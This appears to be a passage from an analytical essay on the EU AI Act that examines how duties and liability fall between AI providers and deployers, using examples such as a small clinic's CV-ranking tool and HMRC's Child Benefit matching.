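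Some deployers do not know that they have duties. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a recurring misconception about Article 26: "That is the vendor's job." This is one adviser's experience with clients, so it does not show how common the belief is.

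The usual reply is that only deployers know the context. The provider of the review tool does not know how many claims are wrongful in a particular city, how many officials work there or whether payments stop during a review. HMRC's Child Benefit scheme supports this reply, because HMRC could have prevented much of the harm by checking the matches before it suspended payments, though better travel data might also have reduced it.

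This reply justifies giving deployers information and duties, but not leaving them to solve every problem. Suppose a clinic with one recruiter receives 900 applications, and the provider of its CV tool instructs it to "verify all rankings manually". At four minutes each, that takes 60 hours, and the clinic has little reason to use the tool. If the provider has found that the errors mainly affect the 90 applicants with foreign qualifications, it can tell the clinic to check those, which takes six hours. The clinic can act on this advice because the provider found out where the errors occur.

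The Act supports this distinction. The provider must make feasible design changes before it relies on warnings, and it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. If a competent provider would know that small clinics cannot verify 900 rankings, their failure to verify them is foreseeable misuse, and the provider cannot treat the remaining risk as acceptable by assuming that the clinics will check. Public instructions also let a clinic compare products before it buys one.

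Whether disclosing a risk shifts liability from the provider to the deployer depends on the type of harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced if someone else, such as a deployer, contributed to the damage, and a contract cannot exclude it. A patient who was diagnosed late can claim full compensation from the provider if the product was defective and caused her injury, even if the clinic ignored a warning.

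The critics are largely right about discrimination. The nurse's main claim is against the hospital, which can recover the compensation from the provider only if their contract or national law allows it. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a clause that makes the provider pay for discrimination caused by defects it failed to disclose. A small clinic will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.
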